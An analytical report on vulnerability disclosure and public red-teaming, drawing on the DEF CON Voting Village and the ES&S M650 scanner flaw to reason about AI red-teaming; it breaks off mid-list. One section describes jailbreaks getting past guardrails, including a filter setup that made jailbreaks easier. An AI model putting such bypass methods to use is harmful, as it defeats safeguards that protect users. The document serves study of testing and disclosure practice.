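# Public hacking events and slow fixes: what the DEF CON Voting Village record suggests for public red-teaming of AI products

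## Background: how a flaw is found, reported and fixed

At a public hacking event, organisers invite outsiders to attack a product under stated rules and report what they find. Visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference have attacked commercial voting machines at one such event, the Voting Village, since 2017. Organisers at DEF CON ran similar events for AI systems in 2023 and 2024.

These events keep leading to the same problem. A visitor with no connection to the vendor (the company that makes or runs the product and can change it) breaks into a machine in front of an audience. The vendor has no fix (a change that removes or reduces the weakness), and customers elsewhere are using the same type of machine. Somebody must then decide whether to tell only the vendor, or also the customers, a government agency or the public. Publishing the method lets customers judge their risk but also shows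 attackers what to do. If everyone keeps quiet, customers keep relying on a machine they might not trust if they knew about the weakness.

### One software flaw from report to repair

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a system's security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, defines it more formally in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy. The policy does not have to be written down. For example, a flaw that lets strangers run programs on a website's server is a vulnerability even if the owner never wrote a rule against it.

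A vulnerability of that kind turned up in late 2025 in React, a free toolkit for building websites. React lets a visitor's browser ask the server to run certain functions, and the server has to decode each request before acting on it. A flaw in the decoding step let an attacker with no account or password run their own code on the server by sending a specially built request. The flaw scored 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

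The table sets the dates that the React team (2025) published against the six phases in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

| Phase | What happened with the React flaw |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, found the faulty decoding step. |
| Reporting | On 29 November he reported it through a programme run by Meta, the company where React began. |
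| Validation and prioritisation | On 30 November Meta's security staff confirmed the report and began work with the React team. |
| Remediation | On 1 December the team had a fix, and began testing it with hosting companies, which also set up temporary protections. |
| Public awareness | On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the flaw. |
| Deployment | From 3 December each website's operator had to install the new version. |

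The last row is easy to overlook. After the vendor releases a software fix, or patch, somebody else usually has to install it, and their system stays vulnerable until they do. Next.js and several other toolkits contained or relied on React's faulty code, so their users had to update too. The React team warned operators not to depend on the hosting companies' temporary protections.

Attackers were quick to use the flaw. By the afternoon of 4 December another researcher had published working attack code, as the security company Rapid7 (2025) confirmed in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*. The next morning the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The public database GCVE (2026) gives the list's repair deadline as 12 December and records that ransomware gangs used the flaw.

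The vendor fixed the flaw four days after it was reported, which is fast, and operators then had less than two days before attacks began. Both the React team and Davidson had held back technical details to help operators. "We're giving people time to patch," Davidson wrote on *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, his page about the flaw. Operators gained only about a day from this, because once a fix is public, anyone can compare the new code with the old and look for what changed.

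How long installation takes depends on the product. CERT/CC says that companies selling software as an online service can often fix it quickly for most customers, since they run it themselves. Software on customers' own computers takes longer. For devices with built-in software, a fix can mean new firmware or even physical replacement, and CERT/CC does not expect either to happen quickly, if at all. Voting machines are further delayed by certification, the official testing and approval of a voting system version before officials may use it. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab tells vendors of election technology to allow time for certification as well as for development and delivery to customers.

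### Who hears about a flaw, and when

CERT/CC sums up the process as two questions that everyone who knows of a vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? Researchers and vendors have answered the second question in three main ways.

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, usually including code that demonstrates the attack, and sometimes without warning the vendor. The main reason, as CERT/CC sets out in *Disclosure Choices*, is that customers learn how exposed they are and can then defend themselves, demand action from the vendor or buy something else. Other researchers can also check the finding. However, attackers get the same information, possibly long before a fix exists.

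Indefinite secrecy is the opposite policy. Its defenders hope that attackers will never learn of a weakness that nobody mentions. Vendors sometimes have other motives, such as guarding trade secrets or avoiding bad press, and may use non-disclosure agreements to enforce silence. CERT/CC states the standard objection: "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." It is hard to say how often secrecy works, because successful cases stay hidden by definition, and so do many of the failures.

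Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. It is used because a warning helps customers most when they can act on it. A public warning without a remedy can leave attackers better off than defenders until a fix arrives. In intermediate arrangements, a vendor may tell only its own customers, which works if it can reach them all, or a finder may announce a flaw but withhold the working attack, as Davidson at first did.

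Coordinated disclosure depends on the vendor doing its part, and most of the friction arises there. A finder who has promised to wait has little to bargain with if the vendor stops answering, so many finders set a disclosure deadline, a date after which they may publish whether or not a fix exists. In July 2026 CISA and four partner agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued advice to vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They recommend that vendors publish a time frame in advance, which can be a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. They also warn that a long wait does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw on their own, and that a secret is more likely to leak as more parties share it. It is harder to decide how long a deadline should be and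 who should hold the details in the meantime.

The same agencies advise vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against "silent fixes", in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes. Customers who do not know that an update closes a security hole are much less likely to install it.

Finders and vendors can turn to a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC or CISA that passes reports between finders and affected vendors and helps set publication dates. A coordinator is useful when the finder cannot reach the vendor, when the two disagree, or when one flaw affects many companies. The vendor still has to write the fix, and customers have to install it.

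CISA's *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting for America's Election Administrators* cites a 2016 survey in which as many as half of researchers had considered disclosing a flaw publicly before it was fixed because working with the system's owner had frustrated them. In the same survey, 53% expected an acknowledgement of their report. Researchers may also hesitate because breaking into a product without permission can violate US anti-hacking laws, even if they mean well.

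To ease researchers' legal worries, a vendor can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise that if they follow stated rules, it will not take legal action against them or cut off their access. The promise cannot stop a third party from suing. Under the sample wording in CISA's 2026 guide, the vendor treats such research as authorised and will say so publicly if someone else takes the researcher to court.

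A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Bounties bring in more researchers, but CISA's election guide notes that they also take more money and staff time to run, and that many organisations start without one. A bounty can come with conditions, and the 2026 guide tells vendors who hire an outside company to run theirs to check that the terms do not forbid disclosure.

### Red-teaming, and flaws that are not break-ins

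Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it fail, to find its weaknesses. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" played the Soviet Union in exercises (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security specialists adopted the term, followed by AI developers, who broadened its meaning. A 2023 US executive order described AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and included discriminatory output and other unwanted behaviour among the things to look for. The glossary definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is just as broad, covering limitations and potential for misuse as well as vulnerabilities.

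"Red-teaming" is such a broad term that two exercises with that name may have little in common. Feffer and colleagues compared six AI red-teaming exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or what counted as success. The organisers of only three published specific examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. The comparison also found that testers recruited online or at live events, who worked under time limits, tended to concentrate on problems where they could succeed easily, and harder ones could go completely untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly cautions that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, although red-teaming works well for finding them. A public event where testers find no flaws is therefore poor evidence that a product is safe, even though a successful attack there is good evidence that a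 weakness exists.

AI testers look for more than break-ins, so they need a wider word than "vulnerability". This report follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system for reporting AI flaws, in using "flaw" to mean any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate its stated or implied safety, security or use policy. Every vulnerability is a flaw, but a flaw need not involve an attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing precedents that a chatbot had made up. These errors harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although nobody had attacked anything.

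Deciding what counts as a flaw is usually harder for an AI product than for other software. Everyone agrees that strangers should not control a web server, but whether a chatbot that gives legal advice is misbehaving depends on what its vendor said it was for. McGregor and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot show that a product violates its intended use until the vendor has stated that use publicly.

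### What testers are attacking when they attack an AI product

A language model is a trained program that turns an input, called a prompt, into an output. Almost everyone uses a model as part of a product. A commercial AI product combines a model with the vendor's standing instructions, filters that check inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and an interface. Guardrails are training or filters intended to stop the product from giving prohibited output, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around them.

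A flaw can come from how a system's parts are connected as well as from the parts themselves. McGregor and colleagues describe a test of the model OLMo alongside a separate filter, WildGuard. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the organisers' setup sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo did not always comply. This setting was looser than the reviewers expected, and it made jailbreaks easier. A tester who reported "a flaw in OLMo" would have identified the wrong cause, or at most part of it.

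Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several versions and modes and which people use through a website, through a direct connection for programmers, or inside other companies' products. A jailbreak that works in one product may fail in another that uses the same model with a stricter filter. But if the weakness is in the model itself, it may affect products whose makers the finder has never heard of.

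An AI product can also give different answers to the same prompt on different tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on questions that most people find easy. It grouped 544 questions into sets of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. The models had no standing instructions or tools, so the results apply to models and not to finished products. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The paper also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The average for those five models was 85.8%.

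The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Suppose a guardrail fails at random on one try in a hundred. Someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of seeing at least one failure, and a crowd that makes ten thousand attempts should expect around a hundred. Each failure would make a convincing screenshot, but the screenshot would look the same if the tester had found a trick that works every time, and the two cases call for different responses. A vendor who retries the prompt to confirm the report may also get a good answer and wrongly close the case.

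One bad output may not show a systematic flaw, by which McGregor and colleagues mean a pattern of failure. To show a pattern, a finder has to report all their attempts, including those that went fine, and how many produced a bad output, preferably over varied prompts. This takes more work than demonstrating a break-in, which usually requires only one success. Rare failures can still matter. If a product handles a million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in a hundred thousand will appear about ten times daily, and for some kinds of output, such as working instructions for a weapon, even one instance may be unacceptable.

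## The Voting Village: what was tested and what was broken

In July 2017, visitors to DEF CON in Las Vegas could take apart voting machines at the first Voting Village. Its organisers included DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, the Finnish hacker Harri Hursti, and Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania. They wanted more researchers to study working machines, and they wanted the findings to get national attention. Election officials also came, and many saw for the first time the inside of machines that they ran at every election but had no legal right to study.

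### How the event works

About ten years before the Voting Village, California and Ohio commissioned official reviews of voting machines by outside researchers. The researchers received the machines' source code (the program as its programmers wrote it) and documentation, but had to sign strict non-disclosure agreements and accept limits on what they could try. Voting Village participants got no source code or other private information and often had to put together their own tools, but they could try anything, even if it destroyed the machine, and could share what they found (Blaze, Braun and colleagues, 2017, *Report on Cyber Vulnerabilities in U.S. Election Equipment, Databases, and Infrastructure*).

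Organisers bought most of the equipment second-hand on eBay and, for the 2018 event, at government surplus auctions as well, so they did not need any vendor's consent. But they could only test what they could get "quickly, legally, and affordably", which was not necessarily what mattered most in an election.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts people from bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted software, including the software on voting machines they own. In 2015 the Library of Congress issued an exemption for good-faith security research. Blaze, Braun and colleagues (2018), in a second report under the same title, say that this let participants look for vulnerabilities without worrying about liability for bypassing the locks. Before 2015 they might have faced significant liability for some of the same work. The exemption does not cover the Computer Fraud and Abuse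 Act, a separate anti-hacking law. Organisers still treat the law as a subject researchers need help with, and they scheduled talks on it in both 2025 and 2026.

The first event was open for 25 hours over three days, and Blaze, Hall and Hursti describe it as "(mostly) free from rules". Several thousand people visited. Some who started on Friday knowing nothing about the machines were teaching newcomers by Sunday, and many of those who stayed longest were between 16 and 19. Nobody assigned people to machines, so some models got far more attention than others. In a notice for a later event, the DEF CON Voting Village said participants would report any vulnerabilities to the organizers.

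### What "breached" meant in 2017

Blaze and colleagues report that by the end of the first event, participants had breached every one of the more than 25 pieces of equipment "in some manner", a phrase that covers very different results.

The worst result was for the WINVote, a touchscreen machine made by Advanced Voting Solutions. It recorded votes only in its own memory, with no paper record to check them against. Carsten Schürmann, a computer scientist from Denmark, took control of one over its wireless network within minutes, using ready-made attack software and a vulnerability known since 2003. He could then run programs on it, change recorded votes or turn it off. Blaze and colleagues conclude that anyone within 150 to 300 feet of a polling place could have done the same at any time while the model was in use, from 2003 to 2014. The WINVote also had a default password that its owners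 could not change and that anyone could find with a web search.

Virginia had already withdrawn the WINVote because of problems like these, so the findings did not expose a machine still in use. In 2018 Schürmann and Will Baggett, a computer forensic examiner, studied copies of the files from eight WINVotes that Virginia had used for years. Four contained a program for copying music CDs and the same Chinese pop song, which an engineer had probably left behind while preparing the master copy of the software. A log on at least one machine showed that somebody had sent an entire election's database, unencrypted, over the internet to an outside company. Blaze and colleagues could not explain why. The machines had also received no Windows updates since 2002, because Virginia's rules would have required the whole system to be certified again after an update. All this is evidence that officials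 did not know what was on their machines, though none of it indicates that anyone changed a vote.

Other models held up better in 2017. Participants copied the built-in software from a component of the iVotronic, a touchscreen machine made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S), but ran out of time to examine it. On another touchscreen machine, the AVC Edge, they read data from an old election in Washington, DC, but couldn't get a copy of its operating system running. Blaze and colleagues call the AVC Edge results "less findings and more features". Participants breached every machine, but the results ranged from limited ones like these to full remote control.

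Careless disposal caused the most concrete harm. On the first day, participants found that the event's second-hand ExpressPoll 5000 electronic pollbooks, the computers poll workers use to check voters in, still held the unencrypted records of 654,517 voters from Shelby County, Tennessee. The records dated from about 2008 and included home addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. Organisers secured the data and removed it from the pollbooks, and one organiser began notifying the county. Participants also changed the pollbook's election settings and made one unit unusable, but could not get in through the network connection.

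Blaze and colleagues emphasized that some parts were made abroad, including in China, and warned that a hostile state could plant malicious code in a whole line of machines before they left the factory. This is possible in principle, but participants observed only where the parts came from, and the 2017 findings do not include any tampered parts.

### 2018: the two-minute hack, the voter database and the children

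In 2018, organisers provided more than 30 pieces of equipment. According to Blaze and colleagues, every model except the WINVote was still in use somewhere in the United States. More than 100 election officials attended, after thousands of invitations and 2,500 phone calls.

The best-known claim from that year is that somebody could hack a voting machine in two minutes, while the average voter takes six minutes to vote. Blaze and colleagues do not name the machine in their summary, where they say 18 states used it. In their conclusion they say at least 15. They list 18 states only for the AccuVote TSx, another touchscreen machine, so the claim probably refers to that model. They describe one very quick attack on it, which opens the machine's settings without a password. The security specialist Rachel Tobac showed this attack in a video viewed more than two million times. According to the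 organisers, researchers knew about it before DEF CON, and on current understanding it could disrupt voting but would not alter votes.

Some less famous results were more serious. Several kinds of voting machine require voters to insert a smart card before voting. Participants made a card that reset itself after each use, so that one voter could cast any number of ballots, and they showed that a mobile phone could reprogram such cards wirelessly. They also set up a mock election without the vendor's software and ran it on the AccuVote TSx, which means that restricting access to that software would not stop a forger. The AVC Edge accepted completely different software without checking where it came from. Two researchers took about two hours to write a program that changed votes on ballots as they arrived by email. More than thirty states let some voters, mostly overseas or in the military,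 return ballots that way.

Participants failed on one target, a simulated election office where organisers had invited them to break in and take records from a voter database. Several got past the web application at the front, but nobody got through the last firewall. The test had no time limit, but organisers had strengthened the defences with Israeli military software since the year before and limited attackers to a standard set of free tools. A real county office might have weaker defences, and a real attacker would have better tools, so it would be wrong to conclude that voter databases are safe. The result does at least show that not every target at the Village was designed to be broken.

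The children's exercise, held in a neighbouring part of DEF CON, caused more trouble. Children attacked mock-ups of the websites on which thirteen closely contested states publish election results. Threatpost (2018) reported that some participants were as young as six. An 11-year-old changed the vote totals on the mock-up of Florida's site in under ten minutes, using a database attack that the organisers had taught. Jackie Speier, a member of Congress, asked on Twitter what a trained Russian spy could do if an 11-year-old could "change votes on a FL election system".

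No child had changed a vote or touched a Florida system. Results websites only display totals, and the official count does not depend on them. Noah Praetz, then director of elections for Cook County, Illinois, wrote in the organisers' own report that the headlines were overstated, "and frustrating given the websites were not actual replicas". He thought the research was more valuable where election officials had helped design it, as with the simulated office, than where they had taken little part, as with these sites.

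The organisers had reasons for choosing this target. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found that most Russian attacks on election websites in 2016 were of the same type, and Blaze and colleagues say that Russia had once put false results on a Ukrainian site. A false announcement on election night could do real damage even if every vote were safe. But somebody would have had to test Florida's site, or an exact copy, to find out whether it had this weakness.

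### 2019: newer machines, and a count that needs care

The 2019 event had more than 100 systems. Hursti told Dark Reading that participants hacked all but one on the first day (*Voting Machine Systems New & Old Contain 'Design' Flaws*). The remaining system arrived an hour before closing, and they hacked it in the first hour of the second day. The number makes the test sound broader than it was, because two dozen of the devices were the same model of ballot scanner from the same jurisdiction. *DEF CON 27 Voting Machine Hacking Village* (Blaze, Hursti and colleagues, 2019) describes about ten models.

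Their main finding, as quoted by Digital Trends, was that participants had compromised every machine in ways that could alter stored vote totals, change the ballots that voters saw, or alter the software that controls the machine. Any one of these was enough, so a machine could count as compromised even if nobody had found a way to change its vote count.

Two of the models were ballot-marking devices, which print a voter's on-screen choices on paper. Vendors had begun to sell them for all voters, not just those with disabilities, and few independent researchers had studied them. One, the Dominion ImageCast Precinct, combined a marking device with a scanner that counts ballots. Participants found that an internal network connected the two, although they looked like separate units in one case. An attacker who took over the marking device could therefore change votes as the scanner read them.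 Both models stored information that might let somebody work out how a person had voted. Simple errors often forced a restart, which could take 15 to 20 minutes, long enough to cause queues. One of the protections worked on the other device, the ES&S AutoMARK, which displayed a warning when participants changed party data.

A newer ES&S pollbook was an ordinary Toshiba tablet that still had Netflix and Hulu apps on it. It encrypted its voter data but stored the keys unencrypted on the same device, and the tablet's built-in check for tampering was switched off.

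Blaze and colleagues' main recommendation that year was to use paper ballots together with risk-limiting audits, a measure that did not depend on vendors repairing anything. In these audits, people compare a random sample of paper ballots by eye with what the machines recorded, and check enough of them to have strong statistical evidence that the right candidate won. This lets officials run a trustworthy election even on machines that an attacker could break into. Paperless machines cannot be audited this way, so the organisers wanted them withdrawn.

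### How much of it was new

Blaze told SC Media that within an hour and a half of the 2017 opening, people were finding things that experts like him had missed in ten years of looking. Two months later, he and his co-authors wrote that the technical findings "were not entirely new". Both statements can be true, but the organisers did not label each finding as old or new, and in 2019 they grouped them all as issues "found or replicated". The table sorts some of the main findings.

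| Class of weakness | Example | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Old software with a published hole | WINVote, 2017 | No. The hole dated from 2003. |
| Default password | Voter smart cards, 2018 | No. Ohio's reviewers published the password in 2007. |
| Unprotected access to settings | AccuVote TSx, 2018 | No. Researchers knew of it before the event. |
| Personal data on discarded equipment | ExpressPoll 5000, 2017 | Yes. |
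| Hidden functions for changing a memory card over a network | AccuVote OS ballot scanner, 2019 | New to the public, but an election official and a former maintenance worker already knew. |
| Connection between marking device and scanner | ImageCast Precinct, 2019 | Apparently. |

Even the findings that were already known were useful. Sceptics had doubted that people of ordinary skill could exploit weaknesses that academics had found with access to source code, and the Village showed that in many cases they could. Repeating an old attack also shows that the flaw has not been fixed. In 2018, participants found a flaw in the ES&S M650, a high-speed ballot counter, that reviewers had reported eleven years earlier. But the Village discovered fewer unknown flaws than "every machine hacked" suggests.

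### The events of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Participants still worked directly on voting machines at the 2024 event. Nextgov's *Researchers race to document voting machine vulnerabilities ahead of November* (2024), reported from the event, described them examining a vote-counting machine used by counties across the country, a newer machine that both takes and counts votes, and a touchscreen machine that someone had gotten to play a Rick Astley video. Baggett said that an attacker who got close enough could scramble a machine's count with a USB device. Hursti said that participants had found flaws that researchers had first seen in 2007.

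Hursti also said that, at most, the Village's staff send "proof of concept" notes to secretaries of state (the chief election officials in most states) and other government leaders. They leave out how to take an attack further, in case the notes become a guide for criminals. An official can learn from such a note that a problem exists, but it may not include everything a vendor would need to repair it. According to Slashdot's *The Nation's Best Hackers Found Vulnerabilities in Voting Machines* (2024), summarising a Politico article, organisers complained that no time remained for fixes before the November election and planned to publish a detailed report. No such report seems to have appeared.

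In 2025 the event became mainly a conference. Its programme, the DEF CON Voting Village's *Symposium on Election Security* (2025), covered audits, state certification, internet voting and insiders who had obtained voting software. The event still included a "voting lab", where visitors could practise a risk-limiting audit, and a talk on "simple hacks" of a Dominion touchscreen machine. Free Speech For People, an advocacy group that co-hosted the symposium, published recordings of 20 sessions.

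The DEF CON Voting Village's *(Almost) Final Speaker Schedule* (2026) was similar, with two days of talks and panels, another audit workshop, a demonstration of attacks on voting by phone, and a talk and demonstration on Dominion's ICX, a touchscreen machine. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026) reported that two executives whose company had examined Dominion systems for the federal government also spoke. Neither year seems to have a public report, like those of 2017 to 2019, on which models visitors attacked and what they found, so it is hard to say how much open testing still goes on.

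### Were the conditions realistic?

Election officials objected early on that a hacking conference is nothing like a polling place. Alex Padilla, then California's secretary of state, attended in 2018 and thought officials had plenty to learn there. But he agreed with colleagues that on election day nobody leaves machines on tables for people to spend hours opening up. ES&S dismissed the 2018 demonstrations as unrealistic. Four US senators from both parties wrote to the company that they were "disheartened" by its dismissal and its lack of support for independent testing.

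The organisers replied that real attackers do not follow rules either, and may get hold of source code that the Village's participants never had. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that in some places voting equipment spends days in a poll worker's home or garage before an election, so 25 hours of access is plausible. The organisers also argued that an attacker needs to reach an AVC Edge only once in its lifetime to replace its software, and that the seals officials attach for a particular election would not protect it at other times.

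Another reply is weaker because it relies on the hacker being a novice. In 2017 the organisers wrote that if a "relative novice" could hack a machine in minutes, a skilled adversary with months to prepare could do far worse. But Schürmann, who hacked the WINVote in minutes, was a university researcher who had studied election technology for years.

Hursti, by contrast, told Vice that a vulnerability researcher does "whatever is needed to find a vulnerability", and that how somebody might turn it into a weapon is not part of ethical hacking. This describes the work fairly, and it also concedes much of the officials' argument. A break-in at the Village does not show how likely someone is to exploit the weakness unnoticed in a real election, with poll workers watching, seals on the machines and perhaps a paper audit afterwards. After the first event, the organisers hoped to run a full mock election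 in 2018, from voter registration to the reporting of results, with a polling place and rules for the attackers, but the one they held was much smaller.

The missing pieces could also have made elections look safer than they were. Participants could not examine real voter registration systems in 2017 or 2018. In 2018 they also had no access to election management systems, the software that prepares ballots and collects results, which formal studies had found to be the most vulnerable part. The 2017 organisers noted that Russian hackers in 2016 seemed to have mainly targeted back-office systems, not voting machines. Back-office systems rarely come up for sale, so an event that depends on second-hand equipment will tend to miss them.

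### Do the headlines damage trust?

The other main objection is that voters hear "hacked" and stop believing the result. Blaze and colleagues counted almost 2,000 news stories about the 2018 event. Praetz wrote that some officials had to reassure voters that not everything they had read applied to them, and he asked researchers to be as careful as possible with their disclosures and language. But he credited the event with doing as much as officials themselves to make people aware that election offices needed money.

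The organisers answered that the public has a right to the facts, and that knowing the risks is better than ignoring them. They withheld some details, such as file names that would have helped an attacker. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, who attended in 2018, supported them, saying that "ignorance of insecurity does not bring you security". He also said that the Village needed to lead to practical cooperation as well as call out bad technology.

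The argument became harder after Donald Trump falsely claimed that the 2020 election had been rigged, because people could now cite any real flaw as support for the claim. In 2024 Baggett worried that people spreading disinformation could use a single small intrusion to ruin the reputation of a whole voting system. Free Speech For People also warned that people countering the false claims had begun to overstate how secure elections were. The organisers' 2026 programme included a panel on the objection, called "Are We Making Things Worse?"

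Neither Praetz nor the organisers cited any measurement of how the coverage affected voters' confidence, so the size of the harm is unknown. The complaint is most convincing about the children's websites and the two-minute hack, where the publicity went well beyond what anyone had demonstrated. Organisers could have avoided much of that by saying plainly what each attack could not do. Careful wording would not have helped with the accurate findings, because, as Praetz pointed out, officials still have to hold elections on machines publicly known to be flawed while a fix waits for certification, and persuade voters to trust the result.

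## The ES&S M650 and why voting-machine flaws stay open

In 2018, Voting Village participants found a flaw in the ES&S M650 that had first appeared in an official report in December 2007. Vendors and election officials give several reasons why repairs take so long, and the M650's history is detailed enough to check those reasons.

County staff use the M650 at a central office to count paper ballots in batches, usually postal ballots or ballots poll workers bring in from polling places. Verified Voting's undated guide, *Election Systems & Software Model 650 (and Models 150 and 550)*, describes it as the most common high-speed scanner among ES&S's customers. Blaze and colleagues list 23 states that used it in 2018. One machine can count a whole county's ballots, so an attacker would need to reach far fewer machines than in an attack on polling places.

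### The same flaw in 2007 and 2018

The M650 reads each election's ballot layout from a Zip disk, a type of removable disk popular in the 1990s. Staff use the same drive to install new firmware, the software built into the machine. McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2007), in *EVEREST*, the final report of Ohio's official review, set out what happens when someone switches on an M650 with a disk in the drive:

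1. The M650 checks whether the disk holds three files with particular names.
2. If it does, the M650 compares the version number on the disk with the version already installed.
3. If the two numbers differ, the M650 runs the installer program on the disk.

The M650 does not check who made the files it installs, so anyone who knew the three file names and had about three minutes alone with the machine could replace all its software. The researchers showed this by loading a harmless program that took over the display. An attacker could change results while the machine appeared to work normally. The attacker's software could also block later updates while reporting to the operator that they had been installed. McDaniel and colleagues kept the file names in a confidential annex.

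Another team on the Ohio study, from the security company MicroSolved, found a different weakness involving the same disk, in which an altered file could make the M650 miscount or fail. MicroSolved's *ES&S System Technical Details Report* (2007) rates this as high risk and recommends fixing it by checking every input before using it. MicroSolved wrote the report mainly for the technical staff who would have to fix the problems. Blaze and colleagues say the vendor also learned of the update flaw at about this time.

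Matt Blaze led one of the Ohio study's teams and Harri Hursti worked on another, so two of the Village's organisers already knew the M650. In 2018 the Village's researchers read the machine's start-up instructions and found the same check for three files and the same comparison of version numbers. They noticed that the machine would accept an older version as readily as a newer one, so an attacker could also reinstall software with known security flaws. They withheld the file names too, but said that all three were common, easily guessed English words.

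The flaw had become more dangerous by 2018. In 2007 an attacker needed time alone with the M650, or control of the county computer that prepared its Zip disks. Since then the disks had gone out of production and counties often had to buy them second-hand, so selling a county an infected disk might have been enough. Blaze and colleagues describe how an attacker could put a hidden installer on used disks and offer them to a county that was running short. Staff would not see the installer when they looked at the disk, and deleting the disk's contents would not remove it. Only reformatting the disk on a clean computer would, and they thought it "very doubtful" that the machine's operators knew this.

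Blaze and colleagues also claimed in 2018, with less support, that an attacker could hack the M650 remotely over a network and that hacking one machine could decide a presidential election. The researchers had found that the M650's network software shared code with a program that had known vulnerabilities, but they could not trigger them on the M650. The M650 also counts paper ballots, so an audit could detect a changed result.

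### What became of the machine

ES&S told reporters in 2018 that it had stopped making the M650 in early 2008, within months of the Ohio study. Counties kept using the machine, and ES&S kept seeking approval for it. The *Certificate of Conformance* (2016) from the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting systems, covers an ES&S system that included the M650 with firmware version 2.2.2.0. The Ohio researchers had studied version 2.1.0.0, so ES&S had changed the firmware at least once since then and had the new version certified.

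It is unclear whether version 2.2.2.0 still had the flaw. The operating system on the Village's machines dated from 2008, and Blaze and colleagues do not give the version of ES&S's own firmware. The Village may therefore have tested old software that ES&S had since fixed.

According to TechTarget's *DEF CON report*, a reporter asked ES&S whether it had patched the M650's flaws and how often customers installed updates. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying instead that production had ended in 2008 and that the machine's protections made it "extraordinarily difficult to hack in a real-world environment". At the Village, a researcher had picked the lock on the back of the machine in under a minute. ES&S also did not respond to reports that its website still offered the M650 for sale. An archived copy of the site from October 2017 shows the machine for sale.

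ES&S now sells newer high-speed scanners. No public record seems to give the date when the last county retired its M650.

### The vendors' objections and the replies

Vendors argued against the 2018 event before it opened. In *Byte Back on Election Security* (2018), a letter to election officials dated 8 August, Dominion Voting predicted that the event would "once again aim to generate headlines". Dominion said it already worked with hackers it chose: federal and state testers, in-house experts and outside security companies that it and its customers had vetted. It complained that the public hears about vulnerabilities but not about the seals, tests and audits that would stop someone from using them. It also pointed out that visitors could pay cash and remain anonymous, and encouraged officials to report any harassment or threats.

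ES&S issued its own notice, which a CyberScoop interviewer described as claiming that physical security would prevent the hacks on display. After the event, Senators Kamala Harris, Mark Warner, Susan Collins and James Lankford, all members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the company. They called independent testing "one of the most effective ways to understand and address potential cybersecurity risks", according to extracts published by Collins's office. They asked whether ES&S would let election agencies arrange independent tests and publish the results, and whether it would supply machines to agencies and qualified researchers at a reasonable cost.

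ES&S (2018) replied on 24 August, two days after the senators wrote. Tom Burt, its chief executive, answered "yes" to each question. But he wrote that ES&S would not give equipment or source code to "unvetted, anonymous security researchers", and would not make assessments of vulnerability findings public. That is hard to reconcile with his "yes" to publishing test results. The company's main argument against events like the Village was that they "may be a green light for foreign intelligence operatives" and make hacking elections "easier, not harder". Burt added that defence companies do not display their technology in such places either.

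Chris Wlaschin, the company's head of systems security, added a more practical objection in CyberScoop's *ES&S security lead* interview. He had seen old machines from eBay, without updates or their usual physical protection, on tables where anyone with tools and time could work on them. He also said people had used research from such conferences for blackmail. Asked for an example, he recalled a 2016 demonstration in which hackers infected a wireless thermostat with ransomware. The demonstration showed that an attack was possible, but it was not a case of blackmail.

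Blaze replied that software companies had also tried to stop researchers in the industry's early days, but gave up when they realised that "the bad people looking for flaws won't tell you about what they found". Jeff Moss, DEF CON's founder, said there was "essentially a civil war" inside companies like ES&S, between executives who wanted to deny problems and engineers who wanted to fix them. He did not name anyone, and ES&S's public statements show no sign of such a split. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency wanted vendors to take part, as Tesla had by sending equipment to DEF CON's car-hacking event.

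The argument about spies is weak in the M650's case because Ohio had published a description of the flaw in 2007, and a foreign government could buy the machine second-hand, as the organisers had. Foreign agents may well have attended the Village, but Burt offered no evidence that they had and suggested that the senators ask their intelligence contacts. Wlaschin's point about missing updates is better, though ES&S did not say which update, if any, removed the M650's flaw.

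### From a code change to a repaired machine

Suppose that ES&S had decided in 2008 to make the M650 accept only firmware that really came from ES&S. The fix would have had to go through these steps:

1. **Writing and testing.** ES&S changes the code and checks that the machine still counts correctly.
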